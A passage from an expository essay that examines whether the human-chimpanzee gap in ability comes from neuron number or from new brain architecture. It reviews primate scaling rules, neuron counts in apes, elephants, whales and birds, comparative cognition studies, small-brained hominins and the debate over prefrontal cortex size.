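The primate rule is less certain than the contrast with rodents. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007), in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains*, derived it from six species, the largest being a macaque. A human brain is about 17 times as heavy as a macaque's, so the prediction for humans extrapolates far beyond the data. Herculano-Houzel reports that a second set of five species followed the same rule. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification across rodent and primate brains* gives an exponent of 0.97 for the cortex in its primate sample, with a 95 percent interval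 of 0.78 to 1.16. A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons could therefore be 6 to 15 times as large. The rodent interval, 1.54 to 1.76, gives 35 to 57 times, so the two groups clearly differ.

The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates have more densely packed neurons than other mammals. But he told SAPIENS that he wanted more data before believing that primates also add neurons at a different rate as their brains get larger, since Herculano-Houzel had studied only about a dozen of several hundred primate species. If the rate is much the same, primates gained their dense packing in a single early step, and humans would still have inherited it from earlier primates.

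### How closely humans fit the primate rule

Azevedo and colleagues compared their human counts with the numbers that the primate rules predict for parts of the same mass:

| Part of the brain | Mass | Neurons predicted | Neurons counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 93.8 billion | 86.1 billion | −8% |
| Cortex | 1,233 g | 22.4 billion | 16.3 billion | −27% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 77.9 billion | 69.0 billion | −11% |
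| Remaining areas | 118 g | 0.62 billion | 0.69 billion | +11% |

Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". In her view, humans may owe their abilities simply to having the largest brain among primates, whose brains pack many neurons into a small volume. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes* reports that the human ratio of cortical neurons to those outside the cortex and cerebellum is also normal for a primate, and that some other primates have a higher one.

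The primate rules predict the number of neurons well for the whole human brain but less well for the cortex, the part that matters most for intelligence. The human cortex has 6 billion fewer neurons than predicted, nearly as many as Herculano-Houzel attributes to a chimpanzee's entire cortex. Azevedo and colleagues point out that other primate species deviate from the rules by similar amounts, so the shortfall does not make humans an exception. But because the predictions can be off by a quarter, they cannot rule out a moderate change in the human cortex.

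The shortfall also means that each human cortical neuron has about 37 percent more tissue than the rule predicts. Extra glia cannot explain this, because the cortex also had 39 percent fewer non-neuronal cells than predicted. The longer dendrites that Bianchi and colleagues found in human neurons would add tissue per neuron, as would additional white matter. Differences in how laboratories preserve human and monkey brains might also contribute. The microscope counts of more than 20 billion neurons would remove the shortfall, but comparing them with a rule based on dissolved brains mixes two methods.

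### Which ape counts are measurements

The comparison with apes depends mostly on calculation. In *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) had counts only from the cerebellum of orangutans and one gorilla. They used the primate rules to predict the sizes of the cerebellum and cortex from these counts, and the predictions matched the actual sizes. This does test whether apes follow the rules, but it involves few animals and checks the cortex only indirectly.

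The published totals for whole ape brains, 28 billion neurons in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, are inferences from the rules. The calculation is easy to reproduce. The primate rule gives 93.8 billion neurons for a brain of 1,508 grams, so for a gorilla's brain of about 500 grams it gives

93.8 billion × (500/1,508)^(1/1.056) ≈ 33 billion

The same formula gives about 27 billion neurons for a 400-gram chimpanzee brain. These totals are not evidence that apes fit the primate rule, because they were calculated from it.

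Herculano-Houzel, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain*, gives counts for the cortex alone of 16 billion neurons in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. The human figure is a measurement. Her chimpanzee figure can be compared with at least one direct count. In 2016, Christine Collins and colleagues dissolved the cortex of one chimpanzee hemisphere and estimated that it had 3.7 billion neurons, or about 7.4 billion for both hemispheres if they were alike.

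Humans would then have 1.8 times as many cortical neurons as gorillas and 2.2 to 2.7 times as many as chimpanzees, so Lancaster's figure of twice as many is reasonable but not exact. If the rule overestimates the ape cortex as much as the human one, gorillas would have about 6.6 billion cortical neurons, and humans about 2.5 times as many. These ratios correspond to about 0.8 to 1.4 extra rounds of progenitor cell doubling, so the uncertainty hardly affects the idea that a small change in development could produce the difference.

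### Whether the human brain is too large for its body

Saying that humans have a normal primate brain can mean that it has the usual number of neurons for its size, or that it is the usual size for a primate with a human body. One can be true without the other. A gorilla's brain seems to have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of 500 grams, but it is small for an animal of 100 kg or more. The cell counts support only the claim about neurons, and the claim about body size requires a separate comparison.

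Zoologists had long noticed that species with larger bodies tend to have larger brains. The anatomist Eugène Dubois, who found the first *Homo erectus* fossils in the 1890s, used other scientists' measurements to look for a mathematical law relating the two. He reasoned that a larger body needs more neurons to run it, so only the brain mass beyond this requirement adds to intelligence. Later researchers turned the idea into the encephalisation quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body. In one common version, the expected brain mass grows as body mass to the power of two thirds, so an animal 27 times as heavy as another should have a brain 9 times as heavy, since 27^(2/3) = 9. Humans have a quotient of about 7.5, the highest of any mammal.

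Herculano-Houzel objects that the quotient treats all brains as if they followed one scaling rule. The quotient also ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, although gorillas do better in tests of ability. For primates, the expected brain mass also depends heavily on which species are included in the calculation. Azevedo and colleagues found that a 70-kg primate should have a brain of 1,247 grams without the great apes in the calculation, and 557 grams with them. An average male brain of 1,509 grams is 21 percent above the higher figure but 2.7 times the lower one.

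Herculano-Houzel and Kaas prefer to leave out the great apes because they think ape bodies are unusually large. In most primates, including humans, the brain makes up about 2 percent of body mass. The figure is at most 1 percent in gorillas and orangutans, and half a percent or less in a typical male gorilla. Large males tend to dominate their groups, which could have favoured larger bodies without larger brains. The rule relating brain mass to the number of neurons also stays much the same whichever primates are included, while the rule relating brain mass to body mass changes a great deal. This suggests that body size can vary without much effect on the number of neurons.

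But calling humans normal is awkward if it requires excluding their closest relatives. Chimpanzees do not fit the 2 percent pattern either, since it would match their 400-gram brain to a body of only 20 kg. If all the other great apes have small brains for their bodies, the last ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees probably did too. The human line would then have returned to the proportions of smaller primates by tripling its brain size, an increase that fossil skulls suggest. The genetic argument concerns this absolute growth, which needs explaining whether or not the final size is normal for a primate.

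### Energy, diet and cooking

Gorillas have the largest bodies of any primate but fewer neurons than humans. Herculano-Houzel argues that this is because apes cannot eat enough to support more. In *In the Light of Evolution*, she divides the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species, from mice to humans, and finds that energy use per neuron is roughly the same in all of them, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. A human brain with 86 billion neurons would therefore need 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of what the body uses.

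A larger body leaves less of this energy for the brain. An animal's total energy needs grow roughly as its mass to the power of three quarters, so doubling its mass raises them by about 70 percent, while doubling its neurons doubles the brain's energy use. Gorillas already feed for at least eight hours a day, according to Neuroscience News. Herculano-Houzel estimates that adding 60 billion neurons to an ancestor the size of an orangutan would require another 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape could probably not obtain from its usual diet. She concludes that apes could sustain a very large body or a very large brain, but not both.

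Cooking could have lifted this limit, because cooked food provides more energy than raw food and takes much less time to eat. Following the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, Herculano-Houzel proposes that control of fire allowed the number of neurons to nearly double between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*.

Her own estimates for extinct species do not fit this timing well. She applied the primate rule to skull volumes and obtained 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus*, 50 to 60 billion for a range of *Homo* species beginning with the early *Homo rudolfensis*, and 62 billion for *Homo erectus*. The increase from *Homo erectus* to the modern average of 86 billion is only 39 percent. The near doubling came earlier, between *Australopithecus* and early *Homo*. The midpoints of those two ranges differ by 24 billion neurons, which is also the size of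 the later increase. At 6 kilocalories per billion neurons, each increase would have required about 144 additional kilocalories a day.

If cooking was necessary for the earlier step, hominins must have controlled fire around two million years ago, but the oldest widely accepted evidence of this is only about a million years old. If early *Homo* got the energy for the first 24 billion neurons in other ways, such as eating more meat or pounding food before eating it, the same methods might have supplied at least part of the energy for the second 24 billion. Cooking could still have helped, especially as bodies grew too. The energy figures are better evidence that large brains required a richer diet than that the diet had to be cooked. They also don't explain why natural selection favoured using the extra energy for neurons rather than for larger bodies or more offspring.

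## Whether neuron number predicts ability across species

According to the third premise, the gap in ability between humans and other apes comes from increases in quantities such as the number of neurons. If neuron number has such a strong effect, it should also correlate with ability in other animals.

An animal with a great many neurons and little intelligence would show that a large number of neurons is not sufficient for intelligence, and a highly intelligent animal with few neurons would show that it is not necessary. If two animals had the same number of neurons but unequal abilities, something else must also affect ability, though neuron number could still be the main cause.

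### Four measures of a brain

Researchers have tried to predict a species' intelligence from its brain mass, brain size relative to body size, total number of neurons and number of cortical neurons. These measures rank animals very differently.

| Species | Brain mass | Share of body mass | Total neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,508 g | 2% | 86 billion | 16 billion |
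| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 1% | 28 billion (calculated) | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | about 0.1% | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | about 0.04% | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Squirrel monkey | 30 g | about 4% | 3.2 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | about 2% | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

The elephant's neuron counts come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) and the whale's from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The totals for the monkey and the macaw appear in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Birds have no layered cortex, so the macaw's last figure is for the pallium, the corresponding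 part of its brain.

Elephants and whales have the heaviest brains. Squirrel monkeys and marmosets have larger brains relative to their bodies than humans do. A marmoset's brain is 2.7 percent of its body weight, although Mosaic's *Does Brain Size Matter?* notes that marmosets are not thought to be among the brightest primates. The elephant also has the most neurons in total. Humans come first only in cortical neurons, which is a large part of that measure's appeal. But choosing a measure because it ranks humans first fits it to a single species, so a fair test has to compare other animals with each other.

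### Tests on primates and other mammals

In 2006, the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments that had each tested several kinds of primate on the same task. They gave each of 24 genera (groups of closely related species) a score for general ability, and in 2007 they checked how well eight measures of the brain predicted that score. According to *Bigger Is Smarter!*, a Grand Valley State University press release on the study, overall brain size and the size of the neocortex (the six-layered part of the cortex) predicted the score well, but measures that corrected for body size did not.

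The ability score seems to reflect something real. AI Impacts describes a separate study in which Simon Reader and colleagues examined how often field researchers had reported tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in each kind of primate. The frequency of these reports correlated at 0.7 with laboratory results.

Deaner's result favours absolute brain size over relative brain size, but it cannot show whether neuron number matters more than brain mass. The two rise together in primates, as Lefebvre (2012) notes in a review, so either would rank species in much the same order. Whole-brain size also predicted ability as well as neocortex size did, so the result does not support counting only cortical neurons.

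Separating brain size from body size is difficult too. *Whatever you want*, a study of inconsistent results in this field, reports that body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates. At 90 percent, the margin of error for each one's estimated effect is about three times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated, because the variance of the estimate is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as large. Small changes in the data or method can then reverse a result. *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition* (Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik, 2000) had already found that different ways of correcting for size led to different conclusions.

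Body size may still matter, but the usual correction for it is probably too strong. *A farewell to EQ* proposes replacing the encephalisation quotient's exponent of about 0.67 with one of about 0.27, based on how brain size differs between large males and small females of the same species. With the older exponent, a 3-kg capuchin with a 52-gram brain scores about 20 percent higher than a 120-kg gorilla with a 500-gram brain. With the newer one, the gorilla scores 3.5 times as high as the capuchin, which agrees much better with tests of ability. Deaner himself thinks some correction is probably necessary, since men have larger brains than women on average but their IQs don't consistently differ.

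*Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review, cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at opening a latched box with food inside. Bears opened it most often. Yet a brown bear's cortex, though about ten times the size of a cat's, has roughly the same number of neurons, some 250 million, according to Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*. Strength and persistence help bears open a box, so their success doesn't prove that they are more intelligent than cats, but it does show that neuron number is not the only thing that affects scores on such tests.

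### The self-control study

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, which avoided the problem of combining experiments from many laboratories. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in the same place, then watches someone move it elsewhere. It fails if it searches the old place. In the other task, an animal learns to get food by reaching into the side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

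Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best and explained considerably more of the variation than volume corrected for body mass. Among primates, species with more varied diets scored higher, while social group size made little difference.

Both tasks test whether an animal can hold back a movement, which is a much narrower ability than general intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that it is much narrower even than self-control, which usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

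A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, argues that only monkeys and apes can hold back such responses. On the A-not-B task, the 14 monkey and ape species scored far above chance, while lemurs, birds and rodents did not. The test statistics imply that monkeys and apes averaged about 2.2 standard deviations above chance and birds about 0.4. But with only three bird species, their average would have had to reach about 1.7 to be significant, so the result is weak evidence that birds lack the ability.

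The reanalysis also stresses that brain size predicted scores among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals (*p* = 0.71). That figure is for the A-not-B task alone, and on their other measures MacLean and colleagues did find a significant link between brain size and scores outside the primates.

Broader tests weaken the pattern somewhat. *The lemur baseline* tested three lemur species on a set of tasks already used with monkeys and apes. The lemurs did worse on problems about objects, space and quantity, but equally well on social ones. One was the grey mouse lemur, whose brain weighs less than 2 grams.

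### Why related species are not independent data points

Suppose the ancestor of five ape species evolved a large brain and, separately, skill with tools, while five monkey species kept small brains and had no such skill. Brain size and tool skill would correlate perfectly across the ten species. But the apes inherited both traits from one ancestor, so each trait changed only once, and the two changes may have been unrelated.

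Biologists correct for this with a regression that takes the family tree into account. In a simple version, the ability of species *i* is

ability*ᵢ* = *a* + *b* × log(brain size*ᵢ*) + *eᵢ*

where *eᵢ* is whatever brain size leaves unexplained. An ordinary regression treats these leftovers as unrelated. The corrected one assumes that two species' leftovers have a correlation *ρ* equal to the share of their history that they have in common:

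*ρ* = shared time / total time

For instance, suppose a tree begins 25 million years ago, when the macaque line split from the line leading to humans and chimpanzees. If humans and chimpanzees split 6 million years ago, they shared 19 of those 25 million years, so *ρ* = 0.76. For estimating an average, two such species provide as much information as 2/(1 + 0.76) ≈ 1.1 independent ones.

MacLean and colleagues made a correction of this kind, and the effect of brain size remained. The correction assumes that traits change at a fairly steady rate, but brain size in the human line did not. It also can't make up for a lack of independent cases. The great apes probably inherited much of their brain size from one ancestor, so their high scores count as little more than one case. Elephants, whales and birds are more informative because they evolved large brains or large numbers of neurons separately.

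### Elephants and whales

The African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, whereas the elephant has 45. Its cortex is more than twice as heavy as ours but has about a third as many neurons.

Herculano-Houzel writes in Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* that her team had expected the elephant to have as few as 3 billion neurons in its cortex and 21 billion in its cerebellum. They found nearly twice as many in the cortex and about twelve times as many in the cerebellum. The prediction was badly wrong about the cerebellum, but it was right in the respect that mattered most to her, because the cortical count is still far below the human one.

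If elephants are less intelligent than humans, a large total number of neurons is not sufficient for human-level intelligence, though a large number of cortical neurons still could be. But counting only cortical neurons leaves out the cerebellum, and it would be easy to rescue any theory by leaving out the neurons that don't fit. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reviews evidence that the cerebellum contributes to thought as well as movement. The comparison with elephants shows that cerebellar neurons can't contribute as much to intelligence as cortical ones, but not that they contribute nothing.

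Few studies have tested elephants directly. The elephants in MacLean's study did badly on the A-not-B task despite having the largest brains of any species tested. Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may lack the cortical neurons needed for such decisions, but she also considers that they may have been bored. The elephants tested were also Asian, whereas the neuron count comes from one African male.

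Whales may be a greater difficulty. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) counted cells in samples of cortex from the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, and estimated that its cortex has over 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales show no sign of having twice our intelligence, so if the estimate is right, a large number of cortical neurons is not sufficient for human abilities.

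The sampled counts may be far too high. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* used scaling rules derived from hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales, to predict that a pilot whale's cortex has only about 3 billion neurons. It also found that hoofed mammals have more folds than primates with similar numbers of cortical neurons, so a whale's heavily folded cortex does not imply that it has many neurons.

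Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the prediction on the right half of a minke whale's brain. They divided its cortex into 148 blocks, dissolved them, counted the nuclei from each and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primate mammals predicts. A primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion. An earlier count based on samples had given 12.8 billion for the species, and the team suspects that the earlier studies sampled too little tissue.

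The count comes from a single brain, and one of the researchers, Herculano-Houzel, is the main advocate of the theory in question. The NeuN stain may also have missed some neurons, but for the older estimate to be right, about a fifth of the grey-matter cells that the team classed as non-neuronal would have to be neurons. That seems unlikely, though it is possible in stored tissue.

Nobody has yet published a comparable count for the pilot whale. If the sampled figure of 37 billion is too high by the same factor of four, the true number is about 9 billion, similar to a gorilla's. That factor comes from minke whales, which belong to a different branch of whales and have smaller brains for their bodies, so it may not apply to pilot whales. Until someone counts a pilot whale's neurons by the same method, whales could still refute the claim that cortical neuron number is enough to predict ability,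 though the best available count suggests that they don't.

### Birds

Bird brains are small, but they contain a surprising number of neurons. Lancaster reports that some crows and parrots have more densely packed neurons than primates do. Their pallium consists of clusters of interconnected cells rather than layers or columns, although many of the cells resemble the pyramidal neurons of mammals.

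Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that three species of the crow family did about as well as great apes on the transparent-cylinder task. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, points out that larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, yet birds equalled primates whose brains were many times larger. Brain mass therefore has some predictive value within each group, but not between birds and primates.

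Neuron number explains only part of this. A rook, another member of the crow family, has about 1.5 billion neurons according to AI Impacts, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee. If other crows have similar numbers, they match apes on this task with a small fraction of the neurons, so holding back a movement does not require as many neurons as an ape has.

The task may be too easy to show what the extra neurons do. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that the great tit, a songbird with a brain of about a gram, also did very well. A test that both a great tit and a chimpanzee can pass is a poor way to compare their capacities. Crows and parrots do stand out on a harder test, which requires refusing a small reward to get a larger one later, and great apes are the only other non-human animals known for doing this well.

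AI Impacts tried to compare birds and primates more broadly. It chose two pairs of animals with similar total numbers of neurons:

- **About 3 billion:** squirrel monkeys and the blue-and-yellow macaw
- **About 1.5 billion:** owl monkeys and the grey parrot

The researcher, Tegan McCaslin, searched journals for reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. She summarised the reports, hiding where possible whether the animal was a bird or a primate. People then rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed and how much each kind of behaviour revealed about intelligence. The main survey used 77 paid online workers, not counting those excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. A panel of six people rated an earlier version.

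On tool use, which the raters considered the most informative category, the two animals with more neurons scored 3.6 to 3.7 points above the two with fewer, while squirrel monkeys and macaws scored almost the same. Birds scored slightly higher on social behaviour, and primates on finding their way and choosing shelter. Overall, the number of neurons made more difference to the scores than whether the animal was a bird or a primate.

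This is weak evidence, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Almost all the raters were amateurs, and nobody had checked the method on species whose abilities are better known. The large difference in tool use arose because McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and counted this as no tool use. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and researchers had studied both parrots much less than squirrel monkeys. With only two species of each brain size, any other trait the larger-brained pair shared could also explain the result.

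*Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* found the opposite ranking in a test of delayed reward, with African grey parrots outperforming three species of macaw. These macaws were not the species in the survey, but a larger brain does not seem to have been an advantage, at least for this kind of self-control.

The survey also matched species by total neurons, which favours birds if pallial neurons matter most. The macaw has about 40 percent more pallial neurons than the squirrel monkey has cortical neurons, so on that assumption it should have scored higher. The ratings were too rough to detect a modest lead, so they can't show whether total or pallial neurons better predict ability.

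Birds are nevertheless strong evidence that an animal can match the abilities of a clever monkey, and on some tasks those of an ape, without a heavy brain or a six-layered cortex. No one knows whether a pallium without layers could support human abilities, because no bird is known to have many more neurons than a macaw. This may be because flying birds cannot carry heavy brains, or because such a pallium works badly at larger sizes.

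Lancaster extends the comparison to octopuses, which use tools and have about 500 million neurons, more than any other invertebrate. But most of those neurons are in the arms, so the octopus is another animal whose total is hard to interpret.

### Small-brained hominins

*Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* are important cases because they were much more closely related to us than any ape is. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 465 to 610 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of 430 ml.

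No one can count the neurons of *Homo floresiensis* or *Homo naledi*, but the primate scaling rule gives a rough estimate. If each millilitre of skull volume held a gram of brain, the rule predicts about 29 billion neurons for *H. floresiensis* and 31 to 40 billion for *H. naledi*. If 19 percent were in the cortex, as in living humans, *H. floresiensis* had 5 to 6 billion cortical neurons and *H. naledi* had 6 to 8 billion, similar to the numbers in apes.

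In 2023, Lee Berger and colleagues announced that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead deep in a South African cave and engraved the walls. If they are right, some behaviour that researchers usually consider symbolic does not require as many neurons as humans have. Many archaeologists were unconvinced. The bodies might have reached their positions without burial, and no date connects the engravings with *Homo naledi*.

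The stone tools found with *Homo floresiensis* are less controversial, since its remains are older than any known modern human presence on the island. Early reports also said the species used fire, but later work at the cave found evidence of fire only from a time when modern humans had probably arrived. Stone tools alone need not imply intelligence close to that of modern humans.

Even if both species were responsible for the disputed behaviour, the finds would not show that neuron number is unimportant. Both may have descended from hominins with larger brains, and could have kept other inherited improvements while their brains shrank. The finds would then be evidence that something besides the number of neurons had changed in the human line. If other hominins were responsible for the behaviour, the finds are consistent with the premise.

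### Brain volume and test scores among living people

Comparing members of one species avoids most differences in brain design. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites a study in which dog breeds with larger brains were better at holding back an action, although breeds also differ in temperament. There is much more evidence from humans.

Gideon Nave, Philipp Koellinger and colleagues used brain scans, test results and education records from more than 13,600 people, in what a University of Pennsylvania press release calls the largest study of its kind. After they allowed for height, social background and other factors, brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with test scores, which means it accounted for about 3.6 percent (0.19 squared) of the variation in scores. Smaller studies had found an average correlation of about 0.4, but researchers' tendency to publish striking results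 probably raised that figure.

A weak correlation among people does not contradict a strong effect across species, because people's brains vary so little in size. If human brain volume has a standard deviation of 120 ml, a chimpanzee's brain, at 405 ml, is about 7.7 standard deviations below the human average of 1,330 ml. For a brain that small, a correlation of 0.19 predicts a score 0.19 × 7.7 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations below average, or about 22 points on an IQ scale. A person who scores that low still talks in sentences and asks questions. A correlation of 0.4 predicts a score about 46 points below average, which is a severe impairment, but many people with that level of impairment learn to talk.

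This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and the counts from five women's brains showed that brain volume is only a rough guide to neuron number. Still, the calculation suggests that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is larger than a steady effect of brain size would produce.

Comparing species by doublings has the same problem. A macaque has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons. A chimpanzee has roughly two doublings more than a macaque, and a human has only 1.1 to 1.4 doublings more than a chimpanzee. If every doubling added the same amount of ability, the gap between macaque and chimpanzee would be larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human. In language and technology, the gap between macaque and chimpanzee is far smaller. Either a doubling adds much more ability once an animal already has billions of cortical neurons, or much of the human lead comes from something other than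 neuron number.

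## Whether the human brain has a new architecture

If neuron number does not explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees, a change in the brain's design might explain the rest. The human brain would have a new architecture if it had a region, a type of cell, a wiring pattern or a learning rule that other apes lack. A larger region, a more common type of cell or a thicker bundle of axons would only be a change in quantity.

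Primate brains have gained new parts during their evolution. *Understanding the human brain* (DeCasien, Barton and Higham) lists several that other mammals seem to lack, including a type of neuron in the striatum and a distinct layer 4 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory. But other primates have these parts too, so the parts cannot explain what separates humans from chimpanzees.

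### Regions

Two areas of the human cortex are especially important for language, Broca's area in the frontal lobe and Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe. According to Lancaster, other primates have counterparts of both, which also seem to help them communicate. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports that Broca's area is about six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the main areas for vision, touch and movement are similar in size. Broca's area is therefore not new to humans, although it grew more than most of the cortex.

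The human cortex may also have more areas. *Developmental dynamics of the prefrontal cortical SST and PV interneuron networks* reports 26 prefrontal areas in marmosets, 35 in macaques and 45 in humans. Without a figure for apes, these counts cannot show whether the ten additional human areas appeared before or after the human line split from the chimpanzee line. The counts also depend on how finely anatomists divide the cortex, and brain scans of people performing tasks reveal divisions that are hard to find in other species.

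### The prefrontal dispute

The prefrontal cortex lies in front of the areas that control movement and is important for planning and decisions. Many neuroscientists have thought that it expanded more than the rest of the brain in humans. *The prefrontal cortex*, another review, cites early estimates by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who put the prefrontal share of the cortical surface at 29 percent in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus macaques.

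Later studies disagreed. Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues scanned 10 people, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys and found the human frontal cortex to be as large as expected for a primate brain of human size, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted cells and found that about 8 percent of cortical neurons are prefrontal in both humans and other primates. But Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, scanned 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques and concluded that the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in the other two species.

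Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the boundary. Gabi and colleagues counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of axons that joins the two hemispheres. This line is easy to find in any brain, but it does not follow the divisions of the cortex itself. Donahue and colleagues compared it with two other boundaries. Their conservative one includes the frontal areas in front of the motor regions that have a visible layer 4. Their liberal one adds areas that lack a clear layer 4 but seem to be involved in thought, which they could not identify in chimpanzees. The prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter (the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies) was:

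| Boundary | Humans | Chimpanzees | Macaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the corpus callosum | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Conservative | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Liberal | 26% | not measured | 14% |

The region in front of the corpus callosum is 74 percent as large as the conservative region in humans and 80 percent as large in chimpanzees, so using it understates the difference between the two species. A much wider boundary changes the result even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a count in which 34 percent of cortical neurons are in the frontal lobe and 85 percent of those are prefrontal. This count includes areas that prepare movements, so it puts 29 percent of all cortical neurons in the prefrontal cortex instead of 8 percent.

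The prefrontal region's share of the cortex also depends on whether one counts neurons or measures volume. In figures that Donahue and colleagues quote from Gabi and colleagues, the human prefrontal region has 8 percent of the cortex's neurons but 10 percent of its grey matter, while the macaque region has 7.35 percent of the neurons and 7.6 percent of the grey matter. Human prefrontal neurons are therefore about 20 percent less densely packed than the cortical average, compared with 3 percent in macaques. Donahue and colleagues suggest that synapses and dendrites fill some of the extra space. Semendeferi (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, similarly found more room for connections between neurons at the front of the frontal lobe in humans than in apes.

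The result also depends on what researchers compare the prefrontal cortex with. With the conservative boundary, its share of the whole cortex is 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Its size relative to the primary visual cortex is 2.4 times as large. The prefrontal cortex is 7.5 times the size of the visual area in humans (105 and 14 cubic centimetres) and 3.1 times in chimpanzees (23.2 and 7.5). It looks exceptional beside the visual area because the visual area grew less than most of the cortex. It looks ordinary beside the whole cortex because the whole includes the association areas of the temporal and parietal lobes, which *A Brain for Speech* describes as growing along with the prefrontal cortex.

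For the argument, it matters most whether the human share is larger than one would expect in a primate with such a large cortex. If the prefrontal cortex grows faster than the rest in all primates, its volume *P* depends on the volume *C* of the whole cortex as

*P* = *a* × *C*^*b*

with *b* greater than 1. The conservative volumes for macaques and chimpanzees give

*b* = ln(23.2/4.4) / ln(134/34.4) ≈ 1.22

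Extending this line to the human cortex of 512 cubic centimetres predicts

23.2 × (512/134)^1.22 ≈ 119 cubic centimetres

The measured volume is 105, slightly less than predicted. On these figures, the large human share continues a trend already seen from macaques to chimpanzees. But a line drawn through two species gives no estimate of its own error, and Donahue and colleagues say that three species are too few to show whether humans are exceptional. *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex* (2017) covers more species and dates the start of disproportionate prefrontal growth to the first great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago. If that is right, the trend reflects a change that occurred in apes long before humans existed.

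The same calculation gives a different result for white matter. Donahue and colleagues measured prefrontal white matter only in front of the corpus callosum, where they found 12 percent of all white matter in humans, 7 percent in chimpanzees and 5 percent in macaques. The line through macaques and chimpanzees predicts about 41 cubic centimetres in humans, and the measured volume is 52, about a quarter more. The extra white matter might mean more long-range connections. However, Gabi and colleagues used the same boundary and found only 5.5 percent of human white matter in front of it, less than half of Donahue's figure. Donahue's study is the better guide to differences between humans and chimpanzees, because Gabi and colleagues examined one hemisphere from one brain of each species, and none of the seven other species that Neuroscience News lists was an ape. Even so, the two studies disagree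 widely about the human brain, so the excess is provisional.

DeCasien and colleagues consider the question of prefrontal size unresolved and think it has distracted researchers from the rest of the brain. For example, they report that the cerebellum grew three to four times as fast relative to the cortex in great apes and hominins as in monkeys and their close relatives. Modern humans also have a rounder brain than Neanderthals, with larger parietal and cerebellar regions. These are changes in proportion. A larger prefrontal cortex would also be a change in proportion, because every other primate has a prefrontal cortex.

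### Cell types

Researchers compare cell types between species by reading the RNA in single nuclei to see which genes were active in each cell. Software then groups nuclei with similar gene activity. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad, Song and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to more than 570,000 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. People use this part of the temporal lobe to understand language.

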